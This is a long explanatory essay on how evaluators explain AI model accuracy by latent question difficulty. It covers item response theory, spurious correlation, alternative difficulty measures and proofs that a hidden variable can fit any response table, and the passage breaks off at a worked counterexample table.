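# Difficulty as an explanation of model accuracy: hidden properties of test questions, how they are tested, and when they explain nothing

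## What does it mean to explain accuracy by the difficulty of the questions?

In the testing of AI models, difficulty is a property that evaluators attribute to a question to explain how often models get it wrong. If a model answers 90% of one set of questions correctly and 60% of another, the usual first explanation is that the second set is harder. Evaluators can count the digits in a sum or the words in a paragraph, but they have to infer how difficult the sum or paragraph is, most often from the same answers that the difficulty is supposed to explain.

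The explanation is often correct, and important decisions can depend on whether it is. For instance, AI models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones. If the extra length causes the errors, developers should make the models stop sooner. If hard questions cause both the length and the errors, stopping sooner won't help and might do harm.

### The table of results

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes the standard set-up. A hundred language models (AI systems that read and write text) each answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the evaluator records a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. These scores form the response matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each question. Test builders call a single question, image or task an item. Here, a solver is any model or person that attempts an item. A solver's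 accuracy is the average of its row, which is the share of items it got right.

A model's accuracy is the average of its row in the table, so it doesn't show which items the model got right. Two models that each get 600 of the 1,000 items right could fail on the same 400, or on 400 each with no overlap. A column's average is the share of solvers that got the item right, and a low average is the clearest sign that the item is hard. When the rows are sorted by score and the columns by success rate, the right answers often gather on one side of a diagonal, because strong models get nearly everything right and nearly every model gets the easy items right. Truong and Koyejo point out that nothing guarantees this pattern (their own illustration uses simulated results, with the difficulties built in). Where it does appear, it suggests that a latent variable underlies the results, meaning a quantity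 that nobody observes and that researchers infer from its presumed effects. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses two latent variables, the solver's ability and the item's difficulty.

Inferring a hidden property such as difficulty is not enough to measure it. Truong and Koyejo compare a test score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. People trust that height as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. For AI tests, we mostly lack that kind of understanding, about the questions as much as about the models.

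### Common causes and spurious correlations

Two events are positively correlated when they happen together more often than the product of their separate chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or some earlier factor causes both, and that in the second case the correlation disappears once the common cause is held fixed. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Among days when the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken as if it works. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Philosophers dispute whether the principle holds without exception (entangled particles in quantum mechanics are the best-known problem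 case), but it works well enough as a guide to reading test results.

The correlation between barometer readings and storms is "spurious" in the old statistical sense. It is real and useful for prediction, but neither causes the other. The economist Herbert Simon investigated such cases by adding a third variable and checking whether the correlation persisted or disappeared. In AI evaluation, difficulty is a third variable of this kind.

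In the causal sense, which is the one that matters for difficulty, a correlation is spurious when a common cause links two things that do not affect each other. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. The standard example is an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then mislabels a cow in a desert. The grass is a shortcut feature. Researchers call its link to cows spurious because a model that relies on it fails in new surroundings, because a person would not use it, or because it has no bearing on the task.

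The meaning of "confounder" has drifted in the same way. Properly, a confounder is something that causes both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, making it look as if one produced the other. Some machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut feature itself, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping it for the causal meaning. For example, if hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors, difficulty is a confounder of length and error.

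### Two models that fail together

Suppose two models take a test in which half the items are easy and half are hard. Each model has a 0.9 chance of being right on an easy item and a 0.3 chance on a hard one, so each model's accuracy is 0.6. On any given item, the two models answer independently.

Two models agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. To estimate how often they should agree from their accuracies alone, an evaluator needs a null model, an assumed process in which the two models are linked only in ways the evaluator has specified. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) gives the simplest one in common use. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, its expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which here is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The models' actual agreement is 0.70.

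| Items | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Hard half | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whole test | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Expected from accuracy alone | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

So the models fail together on 25% of the test, where the null model predicts 16%. This correlation appears only when the easy and hard halves are combined. Within each half, the models fail together at exactly the rate that independence predicts, which is 0.1 × 0.1 for the easy half and 0.7 × 0.7 for the hard half. An evaluator who saw only the combined result might suspect that the models share training data or that one is a copy of the other, though this example excludes both by construction.

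If p is each model's chance of answering a given item correctly, both models fail on that item with chance (1 − p)², and the joint failure rate over the test is the average of this square. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the joint failure rate is (1 − 0.6)² plus the variance of p across items. Every item's p is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.6, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and the joint failure rate is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Joint successes also exceed their expected rate by 0.09, so agreement exceeds its expected rate by 0.18. If every item had p = 0.6, the variance and the excess would both be zero. For two models with different chances on each item, the covariance of those chances replaces the variance, so the excess is positive if the items that favour one model tend to favour the other.

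Reichenbach had an example with much the same arithmetic. The two leads of a travelling theatre troupe each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.89% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3% because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. If both are ill tonight, the chance that the food was bad is about 88%, which is high but leaves room for coincidence. The principle supports inferring a shared cause behind the pattern, but it does not settle what happened on one particular night. When both models fail an item, the chance that the item is hard is 98%, so about one in fifty such items is easy.

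### Three patterns

The first pattern that evaluators explain by difficulty is that models tend to get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. This pattern is very strong in real test results. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six language models on roughly 2,500 questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six were right on 44.86% of the questions and all six were wrong on 8.19%, or 204 questions. If the models were independent and equally accurate, each would need an accuracy of about 0.87 for all six to be right that often, and all six would then be wrong on only about four questions in a million. Unequal accuracies would make that last figure even smaller, so chance does not explain the result. Some of the variation is related to question type, since all six models were right on 58.8% of the theory questions but on only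 25.3% of those that asked them to work through a case.

The same thing happens when answers are numbers and errors can be measured by size. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave up to 15 small models questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of results, the errors of different models on the same items correlated at between 0.41 and 0.83. After subtracting the average error for the item, repeated answers from one model were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032). This is conditional independence given the item, but it was nearly guaranteed because the repeated answers were separate random draws from the same model. It doesn't explain what links one model's errors to another's.

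Models' accuracies also rise and fall together across test sets. If the mix in the worked example changes to three easy items for every seven hard ones, both models drop from 0.60 to 0.48, although neither has changed. A stronger model, with chances of 0.95 and 0.5, drops from 0.725 to 0.635. A plot of old scores against new ones would show that every model scores lower but the ranking stays the same.

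Differences in difficulty between groups of questions can also hide a relation between accuracy and another variable. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tried to predict which topics a model would fail on in various languages, using the geometry of the model's internal representations. Within each language, the predictor correlated negatively with accuracy, often moderately or strongly, but the correlation was only weakly negative when all languages were pooled. The paper attributes this to differences in "baseline difficulty" between languages, which it says may come from how well-resourced a language is and how closely its spelling resembles that of English. This is plausible, but the amount of training text available in a language is at least partly a fact about how the model was trained, so counting it as difficulty of the questions is already a choice.

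Some features of the answer itself also go with being wrong, and researchers discuss length the most. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that incorrect answers often come with longer chains than correct ones. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found the same pattern on tests of reasoning about images and took it as a sign that challenging problems naturally need more exploration. It found no clear relation between length and accuracy on tests that mainly demand accurate perception. The survey also reports that models often write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. If so, length is a poor measure of difficulty, and a long wrong answer may have more than one cause.

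### A regularity without a mechanism

Even if difficulty accounts for all three patterns, it doesn't explain why models get hard items wrong. In the worked example, we can derive the accuracies, the joint failures and the drop on a new test from 0.9 and 0.3, but we can't tell from these numbers whether models fail on an item because of a rare word, a blurred picture or a long series of steps. Philosophers of science call this kind of description phenomenological because it captures a regularity without describing what produces it. A mechanistic model would describe the parts involved and how they work together to produce the result.

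The label "phenomenological" only partly fits explanations based on difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, phenomenological models are commonly defined as models that represent only observable properties and don't postulate hidden mechanisms. Explanations based on difficulty postulate no mechanism, but they do rely on a hidden property.

An explanation can be informative without describing a mechanism. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) distinguishes regularities that explain from those that don't. High tide follows low tide, but low tide does not cause high tide, and preventing low tide would not by itself prevent high tide. The gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules, yet it can explain why a balloon burst when its owner heated it with a hair dryer, because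 temperature can be changed and the law describes what follows from changing it. But repeating the gas law does not explain why it holds, just as saying that a sleeping pill has a "dormitive virtue", a power to bring on sleep, does not explain why the pill works.

An explanation by difficulty can be of either kind. "This model's accuracy fell because the new test has more hard items" has the form of the balloon explanation, provided that someone has identified the hard items by some means other than the model's accuracy and could have changed their share of the test. "Models fail on this item because it is hard" is much closer to the sleeping pill explanation. Unlike temperature, difficulty cannot be raised directly. A test builder can only change features of the items, such as the number of digits in a sum or the amount of noise in a picture, and watch accuracy fall.

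### What the explanation has to supply

An evaluator who explains accuracy by difficulty should define difficulty, and published definitions vary a good deal. In one of its analyses, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* counted an item as hard if both its own model and a comparison model got it wrong, and as easy if both got it right. The Bazi study ranked its categories by difficulty calculated from the six models' own results. Jo and colleagues observe that evaluators usually have no independent knowledge of difficulty and treat the questions that many models get wrong as the difficult ones, which makes difficulty depend on which models were tested. Under such a definition, saying that models failed a question because it was hard risks being circular.

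An explanation based on difficulty also needs some possible result that would count against it. If difficulty is the only link between answer length and error, then when one model answers the same question many times, its long and short answers should be right equally often. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made roughly this comparison. On questions the model could solve some of the time, accuracy peaked when the reasoning was about as long as that of a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter, and declined in both directions. That counts against difficulty as the whole explanation for those questions, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the paper scaled lengths by the average and spread of the correct answers, which by construction pulls the correct ones towards the middle. Length made little difference on easy questions and on the hardest ones, but the model was nearly always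 right or nearly always wrong on those, which left little variation in accuracy for length to explain.

Finally, the evaluator has to rule out other explanations. In the example of the two models, the easy items could instead be called "covered in the training data of both models" and the hard ones "not covered". Every number in the table would stay the same, so the table cannot show which explanation is right. Wrong answer keys are another possible explanation, because every model that gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed item scores a zero. An audit in the study of rough estimates flagged 5.5% of items as possible key errors, and removing them shifted the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so bad keys are unlikely to be the main source of the shared errors. Models from the same family also did not resemble each other distinguishably more than models from different families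 did. That is some evidence against family likeness as the source, but models from different families can still have learned from much the same text, and the study does not name a cause.

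## How is difficulty measured, and does it belong to the question alone?

Researchers measure a question's difficulty in four main ways: by the results of many solvers, by how a single network learns the question, by how people perform on it or rate it, and by what it contains. These measures often disagree, so they probably don't all measure the same property of the question.

### Results from many solvers

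The simplest measure of difficulty is the failure rate, the share of solvers who got the item wrong. This rate depends on who the solvers are, so the same long-division problem has different failure rates among ten-year-olds and accountants.

Item response theory tries to separate the item from the solvers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each solver an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the distance between them:

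P(right) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. The units are called logits because ability minus difficulty, θ − b, is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

Rasch wanted a comparison between two items to come out the same no matter who answered them. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which uses the model to check a university test, calls this requirement "specific objectivity" and adds that it applies within a frame of reference. The formula meets it exactly. If a solver gets just one of two items right, the odds that it was item 1 rather than item 2 are exp(b₂ − b₁), which doesn't depend on the solver's ability θ. If item 2 is one unit harder, these odds are about 2.7 to 1 for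 weak and strong solvers alike. Difficulty would come close to belonging to the item if real answers behaved this way, but the model assumes this behaviour, and real answers may not fit it.

The two-parameter model, which *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) traces to Birnbaum's work of 1968, relaxes the assumption. It gives each item a second number, its discrimination a:

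P(right) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

Difficulty *b* is still the ability at which a solver has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination *a* is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. When *a* is low, the curve is almost flat, so students with very different skills have similar chances of being right, as *R2DE* (2020) points out. The Rasch model is the special case in which every question has the same discrimination. For multiple-choice tests, some versions add a third number for the chance of guessing correctly.

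Once discrimination varies, "harder" can mean different things for different solvers. Take two invented items and three solvers with abilities −1, 0 and 1:

| Item | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (a = 2, b = 0.5) | 5% | 27% | 73% | 35% |
| Flat (a = 0.5, b = 1.3) | 24% | 34% | 46% | 35% |

Both items have the same pass rate, but the flat item has the higher b. The strongest solver does worse on the flat item than on the other, while the weakest solver does much better on it. So neither item is harder for everyone, even though the two-parameter model gives each a difficulty.

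### Two questions with the same pass rate

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 difficult maths questions to 35 language models. Two of the questions had the same pass rate, 37.14% (13 of 35 models), but their fitted difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to which models solved each question. Four of the more able models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved the first and failed the second. At least four other models must have done the reverse, since the totals are equal. Li and colleagues present the example as proof that item response theory does better than a failure rate, which gives every model's answer the same weight.

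The explanation would work for the two-parameter model, but Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model, after finding that the two-parameter version predicted held-back answers less well. In the two-parameter model, a question that strong models miss and weaker ones solve has a flatter curve, and in the invented example the flatter item also got the higher b. (For questions that most solvers get right, it would get the lower one.) In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty depends on how many solvers got it right, not on which ones, because b is the value at which all the solvers' chances add up to the number who were right. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) calls the item's total a "sufficient statistic", meaning that the rest of the column adds no information about the item's difficulty. With the abilities that Li and colleagues list for their 35 models,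 the equation gives a difficulty of about 0.9 for both questions.

A more likely source of the gap is the 400 simulated solvers that Li and colleagues added to the table to steady the estimates. A neural network trained on the real answers produced half of them. The other half answered each question at random, with a chance of success equal to the question's pass rate. A gap of 0.18 in difficulty corresponds to fewer than 20 right answers among the 435 rows, and the random half alone would make the totals of two such questions differ by about ten (one standard deviation). The approximate fitting method may also have contributed. The estimates of 0.599 and 0.778 are therefore weak evidence that one question is harder than the other.

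Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, also prefer item response theory to failure rates, arguing that difficulty should reflect the ability of the models that succeed and fail. They too fit the one-parameter model, which ranks questions exactly as the failure rate does when every solver attempts every question. Only the spacing between questions differs. Among solvers of equal ability, raising a question's failure rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to its difficulty, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. The spacing matters to Sun and colleagues because they look for gaps in a benchmark's coverage of the difficulty scale. When solvers attempt different questions, the ranking can also change, because the one-parameter model adjusts for whether a question went mostly to weak solvers.

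### Progress of one learner

Difficulty can also be measured with a single network, by recording how soon it learns an item. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such measures. One is the number of training steps the network needs before it always gets the item right.

Another is prediction depth. A deep network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. At every layer, the researcher labels the image by looking at which training images have the most similar representations there. If f_k(x) is the label at layer k, the prediction depth of x is

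PD(x) = min { k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for every later layer i }

If the labels at six successive layers are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, the depth is 4, because the label stays the same from the fourth layer on. In an 18-layer image classifier, Murali and colleagues measured an average depth of 2.2 for handwritten digits and 6.8 for photographs of aeroplanes and cars, as most people would expect. The label doesn't have to be correct, so an image given the same wrong label at every layer counts as easy.

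Pointwise usable information measures how much the input helps a given family of models, 𝒱, to predict the right label y. The researcher trains one model g from the family on blank inputs, so that it can learn only how common each label is, and another model g′ on the real inputs. Then

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[blank](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

With two equally common labels, g gives the right one a probability of 0.5. If g′ gives it 0.9, the input added 0.85 bits of information. If g′ gives it 0.1, the value is −2.32 bits, so the input misled the model and the item counts as very hard.

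The definition of difficulty has to include the family of models. Standard information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted text contains just as much information as the original, but every real learner has limited computing power. Murali and colleagues illustrate this dependence on the model with an invented task in which a network has to tell even digits from odd ones. Every even digit in the training set has a white patch in the bottom left corner, and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A network that keeps track of position can get the answer from the patch, but one that cuts the image into pieces and combines them without regard to where they came from has to recognise the digit. The same picture is therefore easier for the first network than for the second.

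### People's results, and the content of the item

Researchers can apply the same formulas to the error rates of human test-takers as to those of models. Where nobody has recorded human results, they use expert judgement: the school grade a science question is meant for, a rating from one to three, or the ten-point scale that Art of Problem Solving, a site for competition mathematics, uses to compare contests. Some use the time people need to finish the task.

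Researchers can measure difficulty from an item's content without anyone attempting it. They count the words in the question, the characters in the reference answer or the steps in a worked solution, or they grade the item by the knowledge and skills it demands. The number of steps depends on the solver, even though content-based measures seem the most likely to capture a property of the question alone. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) gives the example of a calculus student who finds a derivative in a few steps using the usual rules, while a beginner who knows only the definition needs many. Li and colleagues add that step counts don't account for shortcuts or for how heavy the arithmetic is.

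Rewording a question can also affect results without changing the steps needed to solve it. Li and colleagues collected rewritten questions in which only the surface had changed. For example, one rewrite added the letters L and R and an explicit equation to a puzzle about left-handed and right-handed table tennis players. On such rewrites, accuracy fell from 80% to 69% for easy questions and from 62.5% to 44% for hard ones. The old and new versions are equally difficult by a count of steps, but the new ones are harder by failure rate. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' lack of robustness rather than to the difficulty of the questions. That is reasonable if difficulty means depth of reasoning, but odd if it means what their own fitted scale measures.

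### How far the measures agree

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared difficulty for models with several of the human and content-based measures. For each of six tests, they fitted a separate Rasch model to the published results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models. They then computed rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the items in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated.

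| Measure | Test | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH (competition problems) | 0.56 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | −0.28 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |

The two positive figures are the highest that Kordi and colleagues found. Most of the others were weak, including those for school grade and expert ratings, and the same measure could give a positive figure on one test and a negative one on another. The researchers conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their results support this, but the human and content-based measures don't consistently agree with each other either, so the disagreement isn't only between people and models.

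Li and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.34, between their fitted difficulties and levels on the Art of Problem Solving scale. The plain failure rate also had a correlation of 0.34 with those levels, as expected, since their model ranks the items in nearly the same order as the failure rate does.

Two measures of difficulty can correlate weakly across individual items and still show a clear trend in group averages. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared fitted difficulties with the five human-assigned levels on 500 MATH problems, and found that the median difficulty for models generally rose with each level, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The spread within a level also grew overall as the levels rose. A set of level 5 problems will therefore probably be harder for models than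 a set of level 1 problems, but the human rating is a poor guide to how hard any one problem will be.

On the problems humans find hardest, experts' difficulty ratings can have almost no relation to model accuracy. Helzerman and colleagues ran six language models on samples of 1,000 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. The experts' ratings correlated moderately, at about 0.35 to 0.40, with several features of the models' solutions, including whether they were correct, how long they were and how low a probability the model gave its least likely word. On 360 problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates, the ratings correlated at 0.80 with human contestants' scores but below 0.10 with the models' accuracy, solution length and word probabilities. The models' accuracy was about the same at each of the three difficulty levels.

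A range of only three neighbouring levels usually weakens correlations, but the human scores covered the same range. The 0.80 may slightly overstate how well experts judge difficulty, since people who rate old contest problems can know how contestants did on them. A bigger limitation is that all six models were small or dated by 2026 and none was a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show how stronger models would fare. It does show that a difficulty scale can work well for one population of solvers and be nearly useless for another.

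Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested whether a model's internal state contains information about difficulty. They trained probes on 60 language models. Each probe is a simple linear formula that predicts a question's difficulty from the numbers the model computes while processing it. For problems from the AMC, a series of American school mathematics competitions, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty labels based on human results. The best correlation was 0.81 for programming contest problems, also with human labels, and 0.58 for GSM8K, where the labels came from language models' results.

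Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. That may be right, but they compare human labels on AMC problems with model-derived labels on GSM8K, so both the labels and the questions differ. AMC problems range from middle school exercises to problems that few school leavers can solve. GSM8K contains only grade-school arithmetic, so its questions may vary less in difficulty, leaving less for any probe to detect. A cleaner test would use both kinds of label on the same questions.

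Their finding also doesn't contradict that of Kordi and colleagues. A network can encode that people find a certain kind of problem hard, which it might well have learned from its training text, without failing on that kind more often.

### Can a single question be hard in itself?

These disagreements might only show that some of the measures are bad. There is also an argument that no measure of difficulty could succeed if it ignored solvers entirely.

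Take a question with a definite answer, such as whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. Consider two programs, one that prints "yes" whatever the input and one that prints "no". One of them answers the question correctly and at once. We may not know which one, but it exists. The same goes for any other single item, since some program has the right answer stored and only needs to print it. If the difficulty of an item is the effort that the best possible solver would need, then every item is equally easy. (This has a practical counterpart: a language model that met a test question together with its answer during training may only have to recall it.)

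Computer scientists usually avoid the problem by studying how the computation a method needs grows with input length, over an infinite family of inputs that no finite list of stored answers could cover. Calling a single input hard requires restricting the solvers instead, either to some class or to programs below a certain size.

Orponen, Ko, Schöning and Watanabe worked out a formal version, called instance complexity, in the 1980s. Kummer defines it in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*. Let A be the set of inputs for which the right answer is "yes", such as the prime numbers. A program is admissible if it halts on every input with the answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". The instance complexity of an input x, written ic(x : A), is the length of the shortest admissible program that gives the right answer for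 x.

The program that always prints "yes" is not admissible, because it is wrong about every number that isn't prime. A more careful program with a stored answer is: "if the input is x, answer yes; otherwise answer don't know". But this program has to contain x, or a recipe for producing it. The length of the shortest such recipe is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written C(x). Storing the answer therefore costs about C(x), and for some constant c that doesn't depend on x,

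ic(x : A) ≤ C(x) + c

Many inputs can be answered by a program much shorter than one that stores the answer. For example, a short program that answers "no" to every even number above 2, and "don't know" to everything else, handles half of all numbers. An input is hard in this sense when no admissible program is much shorter than the one that stores its answer, so a general method saves little over memorising the case.

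This is about as close as anyone has come to defining the difficulty of a single input, but it still depends on several choices. Program length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can add or subtract a constant. That constant doesn't matter over infinitely many inputs, which is why the theorems concern infinite sets, but it could account for the entire difference in difficulty for one exam question. The definition also needs the set A. A test question about a treaty or a poem doesn't come with a family of related questions on which the program must avoid mistakes, and the difficulty value would change with the family chosen.

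Instance complexity has a further limitation for problems that computers can solve in principle. If one program correctly decides every input, as programs for recognising primes do, its length is a fixed upper limit on the instance complexity of all inputs. The measure then can't reflect that the program needs a second for one number and a century for another. Researchers deal with this by adding a time limit. *Certificate-Sensitive Subset Sum* (2025) uses this time-limited version to study whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Its method stores the distinct sums that a list can produce, so the size of the program depends on the structure of the list. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce only 11 different sums, counting zero, because many combinations have the same total, while 1, 2, 4 and 8 produce 16. The method gives an upper bound on the complexity of each list,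 but not its exact value.

A problem can be hard as a whole without containing any inputs that are hard individually. Orponen and colleagues had conjectured that a set has infinitely many hard inputs whenever a program can list its members but no program can decide for every input whether it belongs. Kummer refuted this by constructing such a set in which every input x has an instance complexity of at most about the logarithm of C(x), far below the program length needed to store the answer. The conjecture does hold for several important classes of sets.

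### Questions that are hard for every realistic solver

All this may be true but irrelevant, because no evaluator cares about a program that happens to have the right answer stored. Realistic solvers have limited time and memory and haven't seen the question before, and some properties of questions might make all of them more likely to fail.

The best example comes from logic puzzles that a computer generates at random. In 3-SAT, a solver must find out whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition gives a value for three of the variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has that value. An assignment is easy to find when there are few conditions per variable, and a contradiction soon turns up when there are very many. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) describes this "easy-hard-easy" pattern,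 with the really hard puzzles near a critical ratio that early studies put at about 4.25 conditions per variable. Puzzles of this kind quickly became standard tests for the best algorithms.

Anyone can calculate this ratio without running a solver, and it predicts trouble for algorithms that work in very different ways. This is strong evidence that difficulty is more than a label for whatever a particular group of solvers got wrong. But researchers discovered the pattern by running algorithms, and according to the same work, it was still an open question exactly what makes puzzles near the threshold hard. The prediction also applies to typical random puzzles, so a puzzle at the critical ratio can be easy if it has exploitable structure.

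Similarly, if a simple question is encrypted with a strong cipher, every realistic solver without the key will fail it. A solver with the key can answer the same text, so the difficulty does not depend on the text alone.

Language models provide weaker evidence of the same type. Kordi and colleagues used models to rank each test's questions by difficulty and divided the questions into ten groups. When they then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had played no part in the ranking, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. So the ranking reflects more than the quirks of the models that produced it, though it could still reflect something that language models share with one another but not with people.

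The relative view and the opposing view are compatible if difficulty is a relation between a question and a class of solvers. We call salt soluble, even though it hardly dissolves in oil, because we take the solvent to be water. Similarly, an evaluator can call a question hard without naming the solvers, as long as all the solvers under discussion would rank the questions in roughly the same order of difficulty. In the Rasch model, this condition holds exactly because the curves for different questions never cross. For Putnam problems, it held well enough between experts and human contestants but failed for the six language models.

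## Why can a hidden difficulty be fitted to any results, and what could refute it?

Every possible table of right and wrong answers has some hidden variable that fits it. Finding that a fitted difficulty accounts for all the agreement between models therefore means very little, unless the fit had to obey restrictions that the results could have broken.

### A hidden variable for every table

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that a hidden variable can make any list of yes-or-no results conditionally independent if and only if the results have a joint distribution, meaning a consistent set of probabilities for every combination of results. Some sets of results can't meet this condition. For instance, three yes-or-no variables can't each always be the opposite of the other two, and some measurements in quantum physics have no joint distribution.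 But if every model attempts every item, the joint distribution is the share of items that produced each combination of right and wrong answers, so a suitable hidden variable exists for any complete response matrix.

The hidden variable can record which models got each item right and which got it wrong. With three models there are 2³ = 8 possible values, and an item that models A and C got right and model B got wrong has the value 101. Each model's result is the same for every item with this value. Results that never vary can't be correlated, so the three models are independent within this group and within each of the other seven.

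In the earlier two-model example, a two-valued difficulty (easy or hard) produced all the excess agreement. A variable whose four values are just labels for the outcomes reproduces the same results exactly, so the table gives no reason to prefer the real difficulty to the invented one.

Suppes and Zanotti warned that the "artificial character" of their variable severely limits its scientific interest. But variables that look less artificial are also easy to invent. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.49, a third that correlates at 0.7 with each of them accounts for the correlation completely, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This third variable only partly determines each quantity, but the arithmetic alone is no reason to think it exists.

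Jo and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for AI models in 2026. A hidden variable with at most 2^m values can reproduce any distribution of right and wrong answers from m models. The limit is 1,024 values for ten models and about 34 billion for 35, although a real table of results never needs more values than it has items.

They also showed what happens as an evaluator approaches this extreme through a series of null models, each of which includes the one before as a special case. For example, the series might start with the solvers' abilities alone, then add one difficulty for each item, then a second, and so on. No step can make the best fit to the observed distribution worse. If the fit eventually gets as close as we like, the average residual covariance between any two solvers shrinks to zero. (The residual is the actual result minus the chance of success under the null model.)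 The proof bounds this covariance by twice the largest difference between an event's probability under the null model and its probability under the observed distribution. When Jo and colleagues added dimensions to an item response model of two large sets of results, the residual correlations moved towards zero.

Even the Rasch model, which gives each item a single difficulty, can fit results that contain no differences in difficulty. Bramley (2011), in *Wood's coin-tossing article*, reports replicating Wood's 1978 finding that random coin tosses fit the model. This is expected, because if every solver's ability equals every item's difficulty, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being right. The model is correct in this case, but difficulty doesn't vary, so it can't explain any of the results.

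### Restrictions that results can break

Junker (1990), in *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*, sets out three assumptions that together give a hidden variable some content. Junker's hidden variable is the ability of test takers, but the same mathematics applies to difficulty if items take the place of people and solvers take the place of items. The assumptions are then that solvers' results are independent once difficulty is fixed, that no solver's chance of success rises with difficulty, and that difficulty has far fewer dimensions than there are solvers.

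If an evaluator drops any one of these assumptions completely, the other two can fit any data. Without the rule that greater difficulty never makes a correct answer more likely, the hidden variable can have a different value for each combination of results. Without the limit on dimensions, every item can have a separate difficulty for each solver, high if that solver failed and low if it succeeded. Without conditional independence, the hidden variable can indicate only whether every solver was right, and unexplained links between the solvers can account for everything else.

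Junker also requires that a useful hidden variable take at least two values and that it can still be estimated after a few columns are removed. The coin tosses fail the first requirement. A variable that names the combination fails the second, because removing a solver also removes that solver's part of the name.

With all three assumptions in place and only one dimension, no two solvers can be negatively correlated across items. Let f(D) and g(D) be the chances that solvers A and B get an item of difficulty D right. Under conditional independence, the covariance of their results equals the covariance of f(D) and g(D). If D and D′ are the difficulties of two items drawn at random,

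Cov(f(D), g(D)) = ½ E[(f(D) − f(D′)) (g(D) − g(D′))] ≥ 0

Neither solver can have a higher chance of success on the harder item, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, derived a much stronger condition of this type, called conditional association. In terms of difficulty, it implies that two solvers' results can't be negatively correlated even within a group of items chosen by how the other solvers did on them.

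Here is a set of results that breaks the rule:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| A wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
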